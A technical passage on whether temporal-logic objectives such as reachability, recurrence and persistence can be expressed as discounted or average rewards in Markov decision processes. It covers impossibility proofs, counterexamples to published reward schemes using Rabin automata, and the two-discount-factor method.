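The proof does not use the fact that a reward machine has finitely many internal states, so, as Alur and colleagues point out, it covers every bounded reward that depends on the history so far. This includes rewards that are adjusted using estimates of the transition probabilities from that history. Such estimates do not help, because a robot in a very slow queue will most likely see the same thing for the first t steps as a robot in a queue that never moves, and rewards after step t are discounted too heavily to make up the difference.

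The theorem is stated for reachability, but it also applies to recurrence and persistence. A robot that reaches the dock stays there, so it visits the goal infinitely often and is at the goal at every step from some point on. A robot that never reaches the dock does neither. In this environment, "at least once", "infinitely often" and "always from some point on" therefore hold in the same histories. Any given policy satisfies all three objectives with the same probability, whatever p₁, p₂ and p₃ are, so the same proof applies to all three.

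### Paying the robot to queue

A designer who suspects that the robot will be too impatient could reward it for waiting. Suppose the reward is 1 per step at the dock, 0.9 per step in the queue and 0 elsewhere. The robot will then queue unless the ramp is quite reliable. But if the queue never moves and the ramp works with probability 0.8, the robot queues anyway, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. It never reaches the dock, although the ramp would have given it an 80% chance.

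Lowering the reward to 0.1 causes the opposite mistake. If the queue moves extremely slowly, the robot gives up certain success there to take a ramp that works with probability 0.2. A reward of 0.5 is a compromise, but for some transition probabilities either mistake can still reduce the satisfaction probability by nearly half.

No reward does better than that in this environment. This follows from the four-state example but is not part of the published theorem. Let D be the return from taking the ramp and landing in the ditch, so that "ramp" earns p₁G + (1−p₁)D. If W lies strictly between D and G, write it as wG + (1−w)D, with 0 < w < 1. When the queue never moves, the robot queues whenever p₁ is below w, and it loses a satisfaction probability of p₁. When the queue moves slowly enough, its return is close to W, so the robot takes the ramp whenever p₁ is above w, and it loses 1−p₁. The first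 loss can come arbitrarily close to w and the second to 1−w, and at least one of these limits is one half or more. At w = 1/2, a ramp with p₁ = 1/2 earns the same as a queue that never moves, and a robot that picks the queue loses one half. If W does not lie strictly between D and G, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 1.

For every bounded reward and every γ, some transition probabilities therefore make a return-maximising policy fall short of the best satisfaction probability by at least one half. This rules out even the weaker goal of guaranteeing that maximising return yields a nearly optimal policy. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, also describe translations from reachability to discounted reward as impossible even if they only have to preserve near-optimality, and attribute this to Alur and colleagues.

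### Continuous returns and sudden jumps

The theorem also follows from a shorter argument. If the policy, the bounded reward and γ are fixed, the expected discounted reward over the first T steps is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, since the probability of each finite run is a product of them. The remaining steps contribute at most γ^T/(1−γ) times the bound on the reward, whatever the transition probabilities are. The value of the policy is therefore a uniform limit of continuous functions, so it is continuous in the transition probabilities.

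By contrast, the satisfaction probability of "queue" is 0 if the robot has no chance of leaving the queue, and 1 if it has any positive chance of leaving.

Let the ramp work with probability 1/2. If the queue never moves, "ramp" has the higher satisfaction probability, 1/2 versus 0, so it must have a strictly higher return. By continuity, its return is still strictly higher when the chance of leaving the queue is positive but small enough. But then "queue" has the higher satisfaction probability, 1 versus 1/2. This contradiction proves the theorem again, with the same generality.

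Let x be the probability of leaving the queue at each step. For any reward between 0 and 1, raising x from 0, where the queue never moves, changes the value of queueing by at most γx/(1−γ(1−x)) of the maximum return. At γ = 0.99 and x = 1/10,000, this bound is just under 1%, even though the satisfaction probability rises from 0 to 1.

Alur and colleagues note that their proof can be modified for safety, and this is easy to do with the continuity argument. Suppose a robot can park on a scaffold or take a ramp, which leads to permanently safe ground with probability 1/2 and otherwise into a ditch. Everything except the ditch is safe. If the scaffold never collapses, parking satisfies both "always safe" and "always safe from some point on" with probability 1, so it must have the strictly higher return. If the scaffold instead collapses into the ditch with a small enough probability at each step,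 parking still has the higher return, but it now satisfies both objectives with probability 0. This argument applies to persistence directly, without going through reachability.

In some environments, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can reverse which action is optimal. Alur and colleagues give an example with two actions. In the original environment, the first action keeps the agent safe with certainty and the second leads with certainty to a permanently unsafe state. They then lower both probabilities to 1−δ. Repeating the first action now eventually leads to the unsafe state, while the second action has a probability δ of permanent safety. For every positive δ, every optimal policy in the changed environment takes the second action, so it would have a satisfaction probability of 0 in the original one.

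One way to avoid the mismatch is to change the objective. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* discounts the temporal operators, which removes the sensitivity to small changes in the probabilities. If all the operators use the same discount factor, a reward machine with a discounted return can express the new objective. Unlike the original, the new objective favours reaching a goal sooner.

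### Knowing which transitions are possible

The jumps happen where a probability becomes exactly 0. This may suggest that a designer only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. That would be enough in the four-state environment, where a designer who knows that the queue moves and that joining it never fails can reward the robot for joining.

However, this knowledge is not enough in general, as a slightly different queue shows. The argument is again a deduction from continuity, not a quoted theorem. At each step, let the robot move from the queue to the dock with probability a, fall into the ditch with probability b, and otherwise stay in the queue. It eventually reaches the dock with probability a/(a+b). The designer knows only that a and b are positive and that p₁ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

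One queue has a/(a+b) = 1/4 and another has a/(a+b) = 3/4. Slowing both down by dividing a and b by ever larger numbers leaves the satisfaction probabilities unchanged, but both returns tend to W, the return from queueing forever. A ramp with p₁ = 0.5 must have a higher return than the first queue and a lower return than the second. Since both queues' returns tend to W, the ramp's return must equal W. The same reasoning applies to a ramp with p₁ = 0.6, so the two ramps have the same return.

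A third queue, with a/(a+b) = 0.55, must have a higher discounted reward than the ramp with p₁ = 0.5 and a lower one than the ramp with p₁ = 0.6. This is impossible if both ramps have the same discounted reward. So even a designer who knows exactly which transitions are possible cannot always find a suitable reward and discount factor. The satisfaction probability depends on the ratio of two small numbers, and if both are small enough, the robot will probably encounter neither event within its effective horizon.

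Long-run average reward does not have this problem. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock, its average is 1 if it reaches the dock, however long that takes, and 0 if it never does. In the environments with a queue, each policy's average reward therefore equals its satisfaction probability.

Whether an averaged reward can express recurrence in general depends on the reward's inputs. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only labels expresses GF goal in every environment, because rare visits to the goal hardly affect an average. They left open whether a reward machine fitted to the states and actions could do it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for recurrence, persistence and every other objective that a finite automaton can recognise.

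The machine in that proof records every transition it has seen and uses them to identify the end components (sets of states that the agent can stay in forever) in which the objective would be met. It prescribes one action for each state in these components, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in such a component and follows the prescribed actions. If the agent deviates from them, the rewards stop until a new transition appears. The machine may at first misclassify components as closed, but an agent that keeps taking the same actions will, with probability 1, eventually see all their possible outcomes. The mistakes then stop, and a finite number of wrong rewards does not change a long-run average.

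Discounting gives those early rewards nearly all the weight. The proof by Alur and colleagues covers reward machines that record transitions in this way, so no discounted version of this construction works for all transition probabilities.

### Adding states and simulated steps

So far the environment has stayed the same, apart from the memory of a reward machine. A designer could also let the agent learn in a modified environment and then translate the resulting policy back to the original one. The modified environment could have extra states, extra actions, or random events that end a run early. Many published methods for long-run objectives work this way.

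Alur and colleagues define a broad class of such modifications, which they call step-wise sampling-based reductions. The designer has a simulator, or the real system, that can carry out an action and return the next state. Each step in the modified environment may use this simulator at most once. Each modified state u contains an original state β(u). When the agent takes action c in u, the probability of moving to v is

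P̄(u,c,v) = q₁(u,c,v) + Σ α(a) q₂(u,c,a,v) P(β(u),a,β(v)),

where the sum runs over the original actions a. The first term is the probability of moving to v without using the simulator. In the second term, α(a) is the probability, given u and c, that the simulator carries out action a when it is used, and q₂ determines which of the modified states that contain the new original state comes next. The designer must choose all these ingredients, along with the reward, the discount factor and the rule f that translates policies back, without knowing P. The reduction is optimality-preserving if f turns every return-maximising policy of the modified environment into a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability in the original one.

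Pairing an environment with a reward machine is a simple example, in which every modified step uses the simulator once. Another example removes state-dependent discount factors. Suppose each state s has its own factor γ(s), and let γmax be the largest. The modified environment uses γmax everywhere, but each step from s has probability 1 − γ(s)/γmax of leading to a new state that has no rewards and cannot be left. To compensate, the modified environment multiplies the original rewards from s by γmax/γ(s). Every policy then has the same value as before. The designer can do this without knowing P, because it only takes one extra random draw before each simulated step.

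Published reductions for general temporal objectives have a parameter that the designer must set close enough to a limit, such as a discount factor close to 1 or a probability of ending a run close to 0. How close depends on the transition probabilities P. Alur and colleagues therefore ask, as the second open problem in their paper, whether an optimality-preserving step-wise reduction to rewards, using either long-run averages or discounted sums, can be completely independent of P.

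For average reward, the answer is yes, because the reward machine from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* does not depend on the transition probabilities P, and pairing it with the environment is a step-wise reduction. The paper claims to solve only two of the other open problems, but the answer to this one follows from its construction.

There does not seem to be a published answer for discounted sums. Under the definitions above, the answer is no, and the following proof deduces this from them.

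1. Suppose there is such a reduction to discounted reward, and apply it to the four-state environment with p₁ = 1/2 and p₂ = 1. Let the chance x of leaving the queue take the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The modified states, actions, reward, discount factor and translation rule f are the same for all these values, because none of them may depend on P. Only P̄ changes.
2. For each x, some positional policy maximises the discounted return in the modified environment. (If the reward comes from a reward machine, the states of the machine become part of the environment first.) There are finitely many states and actions, and hence finitely many deterministic positional policies. One of them, call it σ, must therefore be optimal for infinitely many of these values of x.
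3. As x tends to 0, P̄ tends to the transition probabilities that the reduction produces for a queue that never moves. The discounted return of each positional policy is continuous in P̄. Since σ earns at least as much as every other positional policy for arbitrarily small x, it also does so in the limit. So σ is optimal at x = 0 as well.
4. The policy f(σ) must then maximise the satisfaction probability both at x = 0 and at some positive x. But at x = 0 it would have to take the ramp with probability 1, and at any positive x it would have to join the queue with probability 1. No policy does both.

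The proof applies to reachability, recurrence and persistence, which coincide in this environment. It also holds when each modified step uses at most a fixed number of simulated steps, because P̄ is then a polynomial in the original probabilities and therefore still continuous.

Alur and colleagues prove a similar result, that no robust step-wise reduction leads from safety to discounted reward. A robust reduction must turn nearly optimal policies for the reward into nearly optimal policies for the objective. Their proof needs this property because it shows only that a policy that is optimal for the reward after a small change in P is nearly optimal before the change. The proof above does not need robustness. Because there are finitely many policies, one of them is optimal for arbitrarily small changes, and it must therefore be exactly optimal for the original P.

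Palasamudram and colleagues write that the framework of Alur and colleagues rules out any reduction from reachability to discounted reward, but the published theorems cover only rewards in an unchanged environment and robust step-wise reductions. The paper by Alur and colleagues left open reductions that preserve only exact optimality. The argument above settles this case only when the modified environment is finite and the number of simulated steps is bounded.

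Both restrictions matter, because an environment with infinitely many states could count the steps and give a reward of γ^(−t) when the robot first reaches the goal at step t. This reward would cancel the discount, so the return would be 1 for every history that reaches the goal and 0 for every other. The value of a policy would then equal its probability of reaching the goal. This construction requires unbounded rewards, which a finite environment cannot have.

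If a single modified step may use the simulator any number of times, it could wait until the queue moves. The modified probabilities could then jump just as the satisfaction probability does, and the continuity argument would fail. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust reduction of this kind exists. They add that it might be hard to use, since there may be no limit on how long one modified step takes. For example, a step that waits for the queue to move would never end if the queue never moved.

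## Counterexamples to published reward schemes

The impossibility proofs assume that the designer fixes the reward and the discount factor γ before knowing the transition probabilities. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proposed a scheme that avoids this assumption. The scheme turns any temporal-logic formula into rewards, and the paper claimed that in each environment it would work with a large enough γ and penalty. Two small counterexamples refute this claim, and the second shows that moving γ closer to 1 can make the scheme perform worse.

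### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

The recipe first translates the formula into a deterministic automaton that reads the labels of a history and accepts by a Rabin condition. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs, each with a good set G and a bad set B of automaton states. A history meets the condition if, for at least one pair, it visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Recurrence needs one pair, with the goal as G and an empty B. Persistence also needs one, with the safe states as G and the unsafe states as B.

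As with a reward machine, pairing the states of the environment with those of the automaton gives a larger environment. Each Rabin pair has its own Markov reward, which is positive in G, negative in B and 0 elsewhere. The designer runs a learning algorithm once for each Rabin pair and checks whether any of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

According to the claimed theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every return-maximising policy also satisfies it with probability 1 once γ and the penalty pass certain thresholds. These thresholds may depend on the environment, so the claim does not contradict the theorems about unknown probabilities. Sadigh and colleagues left open whether the scheme also maximises the satisfaction probability when no policy reaches 1.

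Their two case studies looked encouraging, but both used formulas that need only one Rabin pair. In a 5×5 grid, with rewards of ±500 and γ = 0.98, the learned policy kept returning to two regions and avoided a third. In a model of two traffic lights with 11,840 combined states, the learned controller often met its objective.

The theorem's wording causes a minor problem, because the thresholds for the penalty and γ cannot be independent. Suppose a robot in a neutral yard must cross one bad state to reach a dock, where it earns 1 per step forever. If the reward in the bad state is −w, crossing earns γ²/(1−γ) − γw, and staying in the yard earns 0. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of w = 100 is enough to keep the robot in the yard forever, and a large enough penalty has this effect at any γ. The designer therefore has to fix the penalty first and then raise γ, as the proof in the appendix does. The two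 published counterexamples do not depend on this order.

### Two ways to succeed, with a reward for only one

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues described a robot on a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one cell. The other cell in its row is labeled g₀, the other cell in its column is labeled g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. In every cell the robot can rest, which keeps it there, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its current row with probability p and to the other cell in its current column with probability 1−p. The objective is to eventually stay in g₀ forever or in g₁ forever, without ever entering the forbidden cell.

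The robot succeeds with probability 1 if it goes once, lands in g₀ or g₁, and rests there forever. But the automaton has one Rabin pair for g₀ and another for g₁, and the other outcome counts as bad under the reward for each pair.

Under the reward for g₀, a robot that lands in g₁ pays a penalty for every step it rests there, although it has already reached a place where it could succeed. It therefore goes again. With probability 1−p it returns to the start, and with probability p it enters the forbidden cell. Let V be its probability of ending up in g₀. It gets there directly with probability p, and with probability (1−p)² it passes through g₁ and is back at the start, so

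V = p + (1−p)²V, which gives V = 1/(2−p).

Under the reward for g₁, the same reasoning gives V = (1−p) + p²V, so V = 1/(1+p). At p = 1/2, both values are 2/3. With either reward, the robot fails one time in three at a task it could complete with certainty.

Changing the penalty does not help. Even with no penalty, resting in g₁ earns nothing under the reward for g₀, while going offers some chance of a positive reward. The robot therefore leaves g₁ for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

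The original proof relies on a false proposition, which Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. Under this proposition, if a policy succeeds with probability 1, the same Rabin pair is satisfied wherever the run ends up. Here a run of the successful policy may end up in either of two cells, and each requires a different pair. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) handles several pairs together by adding the index of a pair to the state. This adds memory, but the number of states grows only linearly.

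### Frequent visits against certain ones

The second counterexample has only one Rabin pair, and its bad set is empty. The robot starts in Cell 0 and has two options, "shuttle" and "gamble". "Shuttle" moves it back and forth between Cell 0 and Cell 3, a goal cell. "Gamble" takes it to Cell 2, a goal cell where it can stay forever, with probability p, and to Cell 1 with probability 1−p. The objective is to visit goal cells infinitely often and never enter Cell 1, where failure is permanent.

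"Shuttle" succeeds with probability 1 and "gamble" with probability p. The scheme pays the same reward, say 1, for each step that begins in a goal cell, as long as the robot has never entered Cell 1. "Shuttle" collects this reward at every odd step and earns

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1−γ²).

With probability p, "gamble" collects it at every step from the first onward, so it earns

p(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = pγ/(1−γ).

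Dividing the second return by the first gives p(1+γ), so "gamble" has the higher return exactly when p > 1/(1+γ). This bound falls towards 1/2 as γ tends to 1. For p = 0.6, the returns as fractions of the maximum are:

| γ | Shuttle | Gamble | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.300 | Shuttle |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.540 | Gamble |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.594 | Gamble |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.599 | Gamble |

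In the earlier example with a ramp and a slow road, raising γ corrected the robot's choice. Here, the robot chooses correctly when γ is below 2/3 but incorrectly at every γ above it.

The proof by Sadigh and colleagues fails here for a different reason. They compare a supposedly optimal but failing policy with a successful one, starting from a state where the failing policy is stuck, and assume that the successful policy would earn a positive return from that state. But no policy earns anything after entering Cell 1, and the successful policy succeeds only because it never enters that cell.

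A designer could try to repair this example by penalising every step after the robot enters Cell 1. With a penalty of R per step and γ close to 1, "shuttle" is better if R exceeds (p − 1/2)/(1−p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.6 and 49 for p = 0.99. This is possible only because the objective mentions Cell 1. If Cell 1 is a dead end without a goal label and the objective is only GF goal, there is nothing in the automaton to penalise. The only sign of failure is a long series of steps without the goal, and a successful history also contains infinitely many steps without the goal. Penalising each such step by the same amount would only rescale and shift the rewards, leaving the ranking of policies unchanged.

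### What a discount factor close to 1 optimises

For a fixed Markov reward and a positional policy, (1−γ) times the discounted return tends to the policy's long-run average reward as γ tends to 1. In the table, the fractions approach 1/2 for "shuttle" and 0.6 for "gamble". A finite environment has finitely many positional policies, so once γ is close enough to 1, any positional policy that maximises the discounted return also has the highest average reward. Hahn and colleagues use this fact to restate the 2014 claim in terms of averages before refuting it.

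When each visit to the goal earns 1, the average reward is the expected long-run frequency of visits. This is the sum, over all end components, of the probability of ending up in the component times the frequency of visits there. The satisfaction probability is the sum of the same probabilities, without the frequencies, over the end components where visits continue forever. In the queue and slow-road examples, a robot that reached the dock stayed there, so the frequency was 1 and the two quantities were equal.

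The robot can lose almost all of its chance of success. Suppose "shuttle" reaches the goal only once every k steps. Its average reward per step is 1/k, so for γ close to 1 the robot prefers any gamble whose success probability p is above 1/k. At k = 100, it gives up certain success for a gamble that succeeds 2% of the time.

The objection depends on mistakes that the robot cannot undo. If the goal remains reachable from every state, a reward of 1 per visit expresses GF goal at every γ between 0 and 1. The best return from each state is then at least some fixed positive amount. A return-maximising policy achieves the best return from each state it reaches, so its probability of visiting the goal again never falls below some positive bound. It therefore visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* likewise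 works with communicating environments, in which some policy leads from any state to any other.

### The same objection to later schemes

Hahn and colleagues note that Hiromoto and Ushio's extension of the 2014 scheme can also miss the best policies. Other researchers replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess at first but is deterministic from some point on. It accepts if it visits its accepting states infinitely often, so every objective that a finite automaton can recognise becomes a recurrence objective. This resolves the first counterexample, because a robot that lands in g₁ can guess "g₁ from now on" and collect the same reward as it would in g₀.

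It does not resolve the second counterexample, because a constant reward per accepting visit still favours frequent visits. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the first reward scheme based on such automata may fail to find a policy that succeeds with probability 1 if the environment has end components without accepting states. University of Colorado Boulder's *Mungojerrie*, a program for testing reward schemes, still includes the 2014 scheme, but its documentation warns that the results may be incorrect and refers to the two counterexamples.

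Reward machines written by hand can have the same fault. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling wire blocks the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid it by walking from A to B through the other two rooms and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens a shorter circuit. If the paths between neighbouring rooms are equally long, a safe round takes six of them and a short round takes four. Per path walked, the safe policy averages 1/6 of a round and the risky one 0.8/4 = 1/5, so a robot maximising discounted reward takes the risk when γ is close to 1. To prevent this, the paper has the robot first maximise the probability of completing infinitely many rounds, and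 use the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

### Why Rabin conditions need extra memory

The first counterexample rules out one way of deriving rewards from a Rabin condition. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) rules out a much larger class. It proves that for some Rabin automata, no scheme works if the reward depends only on the automaton's current transition and on parameters that the designer may adjust to the environment, such as γ or the size of a penalty. The result covers schemes that combine rewards as a discounted sum, a total or a long-run average, or by any other method for which choosing at random between optimal positional policies is again optimal.

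The proof depends on which parts of the automaton a history uses infinitely often. If two such sets of parts are each accepted, a working scheme requires that their union also be accepted, provided some history can use all of its parts infinitely often. The same must hold for rejected sets. Rabin conditions guarantee this closure under union only for the rejected sets.

For example, let the objective be "eventually always a, or eventually always b", and let the agent choose freely between the labels a and b at each step. A Rabin automaton with a single state can recognise this objective if its good and bad sets consist of transitions instead of states. The reward then depends only on the current label. "Always a" and "always b" both succeed with probability 1, so under the paper's definition of a translation both must have nearly the highest possible return. An agent that flips a fair coin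 at each step earns the mean of these two returns, which is also nearly the highest. But it fails the objective, because with probability 1 it produces both labels infinitely often.

This definition is stricter than requiring a reward to be optimality-preserving, which allows some successful policies to earn less than others. But the one-state automaton fails the weaker condition too. Suppose chance sends the agent into one of two rooms. In the first it can repeat a forever or alternate between a and b, starting with a. In the second it can repeat b forever or alternate, starting with b. Repeating has the higher discounted return in the first room only if a earns more than b, and in the second only if b earns more than a. No reward for the two labels meets both requirements at any γ, even if the designer knows everything about the environment.

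Adding one state to the automaton removes this conflict. If the automaton remembers the previous label, the reward can be 1 for repeating a label and 0 for switching, and the agent then repeats in both rooms. Hahn and colleagues note that a two-state automaton can recognise this objective with a parity condition. Such a condition gives each transition a number and accepts or rejects a run according to the largest number that occurs infinitely often. Parity conditions have translations that need no further memory.

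They also explain the result using the objective's negation. Reversing the sign of every reward would turn a translation of an objective into a translation of its negation. For discounted and average rewards, there is always an optimal policy that is positional, meaning it takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. But the negation of the example requires both a and b infinitely often, which a positional policy cannot always achieve.

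Recurrence and persistence do not have this problem, because their accepted sets and their rejected sets are each closed under union. A set of states that contains the goal still contains it when other states are added, and a union of sets without the goal does not contain it either. Both objectives can be translated without extra memory, but the reward or the discounting at each accepting visit must change with a parameter that depends on the environment.

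## Theorems that let the discount factor depend on the environment

A designer can translate recurrence and persistence into discounted rewards if allowed to choose the discount factor, or a similar parameter, after seeing the environment. Unlike the earlier reward for following a known optimal policy, these translations reward only visits to the goal and leave the agent to find the policy. The designer only has to set the parameter close enough to 1, but how close depends on the environment.

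### Where the ranking of policies settles

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that, for a fixed Markov reward in a finite environment, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and every finite environment has a positional one.

The proof uses the fact that the values of a positional policy, one for each starting state, solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ. Each value is therefore a quotient of two polynomials in γ. Two such quotients are either equal for every γ or equal for only finitely many. Since there are finitely many positional policies, their values cross at only finitely many γ, and the ranking of the policies is fixed between the largest such γ below 1 and 1 itself.

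*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal and optimal for the long-run average reward. It derives an upper bound on this threshold for any finite environment. No such bound can depend on the number of states alone, because the earlier environment with a risky ramp and a slow road always has three states, but the discount factor above which the road is better tends to 1 as the road gets slower.

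Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but not that these policies meet the objective. With a reward of 1 per visit to the goal, a policy that will probably visit the goal often can beat one that is certain to keep visiting it, but less often. A translation therefore needs both a suitable reward and a large enough γ.

### Games without chance

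Computer scientists knew reductions of this kind for games long before they applied them to reinforcement learning. In a parity game, two players move a token along the edges of a finite graph in which each vertex has a number called its priority. One player, Eve, wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For recurrence, goal vertices have priority 2 and all others have priority 1. For persistence, unsafe vertices have priority 1 and safe ones have priority 0.

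The classical reduction first replaces priorities with rewards, giving each vertex of priority k the reward (−n)^k in a game with n vertices. A cycle that visits no vertex twice has at most n vertices, so the reward for its highest priority outweighs the rewards for all lower priorities combined. For recurrence, a goal vertex earns n² and any other vertex −n, so a cycle with at least one goal totals at least n² − n(n−1) = n, and a cycle without a goal has a negative total. Eve wins the parity game exactly when she can secure a long-run average reward of at least 0.

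The next step replaces the average with a discounted sum. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Latest Deterministic Strategy Iteration Algorithms* (2011) describes this step as choosing a discount factor "sufficiently close to 1", and defines that factor from the game. According to *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011), writing the factor down takes a number of bits proportional to d·log n, where d is the number of different priorities. So 1−γ may have to be as small as n^(−cd) for some constant c.

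For recurrence in a deterministic, single-agent environment with n states, it is easy to derive an explicit discount factor that suffices. Let the reward be 1 for each step that begins at a goal state. A failing positional policy visits each goal state at most once, so it earns at most n−1. A successful one reaches a goal state within n−1 steps and then returns to it at least once every n steps, so it earns at least γ^(n−1)/(1−γ^n). This bound increases with γ, and at γ = 1 − 1/n² it is at least n − 1 + 1/n. Any γ < 1 that is at least 1 − 1/n² therefore makes success the better choice whenever success is possible.

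For the delivery contracts with 203 states, this gives γ = 0.99998, although any value above 0.9931 would work. The designer can compute this cautious value from the number of states alone. The proof about single histories still holds, because it fixes γ first and then chooses an environment with enough states to make that γ fail. When transitions are uncertain, knowing the number of states is no longer enough to choose γ.

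### Ending the run at the goal

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed a translation for uncertain environments that adds one new state, the target. Whenever the agent visits the goal, the run moves to the target with probability 1−ζ and ends there; otherwise it continues as before. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the target. If it visits the goal k times, it misses the target with probability ζ^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. An agent that visits the goal infinitely often therefore reaches the target with probability 1.

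For persistence, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton also lets the agent declare, at any time, that every later step will be safe. After the declaration, each safe step counts as a visit to the goal, and the first unsafe step leads to a dead end. In general, the construction applies to the accepting transitions of such an automaton, so "visit to the goal" below means any accepting transition.

Some failing runs also reach the target because they visit the goal a few times first. The proof bounds how often this happens. For a positional policy σ, let a(σ) be its satisfaction probability and p(σ) its probability of reaching the target. Let f(σ) be the expected number of goal visits, without the target, before the run settles in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting.

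1. Every run that meets the objective reaches the target with probability 1, so p(σ) is at least a(σ).
2. A failing run settles in a set without goals, so it can reach the target only before it settles. If it visits the goal k times before then, it reaches the target with probability 1−ζ^k, which is at most k(1−ζ). Averaging over all runs shows that p(σ) is at most a(σ) + (1−ζ)f(σ).
3. Let F be the largest value of f for any positional policy and starting state. Let δ be the gap between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest among positional policies. Suppose that (1−ζ)F is less than δ.
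4. For a policy σ that is not optimal for the objective, p(σ) is then less than a(σ) + δ. This is at most the highest satisfaction probability, which an optimal policy's chance of reaching the target equals or exceeds. So σ does not maximise the probability of reaching the target.

The condition (1−ζ)F < δ shows where the environment comes in. Both F and δ depend on the transition probabilities.

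### A patrol with three routes

Suppose a patrol robot starts at the goal and must commit to one of three routes:

- Route X returns to the goal every 100 steps forever.
- Route Y visits the goal at every step, but before each new visit the robot breaks down for good with probability 0.01.
- Route Z has a 40% chance of a permanent breakdown on the first step. Otherwise the robot visits the goal at every step forever.

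Their satisfaction probabilities for GF goal are 1, 0 and 0.6.

If X is closed, the robot should choose Z, because Y is certain to fail in the end. The robot's probability of reaching the target is 1 − 0.4ζ on Z and (1−ζ)/(1−0.99ζ) on Y. At ζ = 0.9 these are 0.64 and 0.92, so the robot chooses Y. At ζ = 0.99 they are 0.604 and 0.503, so it chooses Z. The choice switches at about ζ = 0.985. On Y, the robot visits the goal 100 times on average, so F is 100. Since δ is 0.6, the theorem requires ζ above 0.994, which is sufficient but higher than necessary.

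If Y breaks down with probability 0.001 per step instead, ζ must be above 0.9985. As breakdowns become rarer, the required ζ tends to 1, so no single ζ works for every version of Y.

If X is open, the robot chooses correctly for every ζ between 0 and 1. It reaches the target with probability 1 on X, but with a lower probability on Y and Z, where it has a positive chance of failing first. Hahn and colleagues note that, in general, any ζ works when some policy meets the objective with probability 1.

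This result is consistent with the impossibility proofs, even though they cover environments where some policy is certain to succeed. The agent here maximises the probability of ever reaching the target, which is not a discounted return. If the designer also discounts the reward for reaching the target by a factor of 0.99 per step, the problem returns. At ζ = 0.9, X is then worth 0.15 and Y 0.85.

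### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues designed a scheme that discounts at every step but uses two discount factors. A step that begins at the goal has reward 1−γ_B and discount factor γ_B. Every other step has reward 0 and discount factor γ, which is closer to 1. An agent that is always at the goal gets (1−γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, the highest possible return.

The first case is the patrol with a single discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per visit. Without the visit at the start, X earns about 0.58 and Y about 49. With that visit included, X earns 1.58, Y earns 50.3 and Z earns 60.4.

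With two discount factors, the value v of each route follows from what happens after the first visit:

- Route X: v = (1−γ_B) + γ_B·γ^99·v, so v = (1−γ_B)/(1−γ_B·γ^99).
- Route Y: v = (1−γ_B) + 0.99·γ_B·v, so v = (1−γ_B)/(1−0.99·γ_B).
- Route Z: v = (1−γ_B) + 0.6·γ_B.

| γ | γ_B | Route X | Route Y | Route Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
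| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Satisfaction probability | | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only the last pair of discount factors ranks all three routes correctly.

The second discount factor, γ_B, does not affect which of X and Y is better. By the formulas, X is better exactly when γ^99 exceeds 0.99, which means γ above about 0.9999. The same threshold applies with a single discount factor and a reward of 1 per visit, because a robot on Y eventually breaks down and a patient enough agent takes that into account.

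The second discount factor matters for Z, where the robot may never break down. With a single discount factor and a constant reward per visit, Z has a higher return than X at every γ between 0 and 1, because Z succeeds 60% of the time and its visits are then 100 times as frequent as X's.

Let r be the ratio (1−γ)/(1−γ_B). When both discount factors are close to 1, X is worth about 1/(1+99r). If the factors are equal, r is 1 and X is worth about 1/100, which is its frequency of visits. If γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B, r tends to 0 and X's value tends to 1, so using two factors removes the dependence on frequency. The values of r in the table are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

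Bozkurt and colleagues prove this in general. If γ and γ_B both tend to 1 and r tends to 0, then the value of every positional policy tends to its satisfaction probability. Their proof has two parts:

1. Suppose the agent has settled in a set of states with a goal, and takes n steps on average between leaving a particular goal state and coming back to it. The value of that goal state is then at least 1/(1+nr), which tends to 1. The time the agent needs to get there costs less and less as γ tends to 1.
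2. A run that visits the goal only k times earns at most 1−γ_B^k, which tends to 0.

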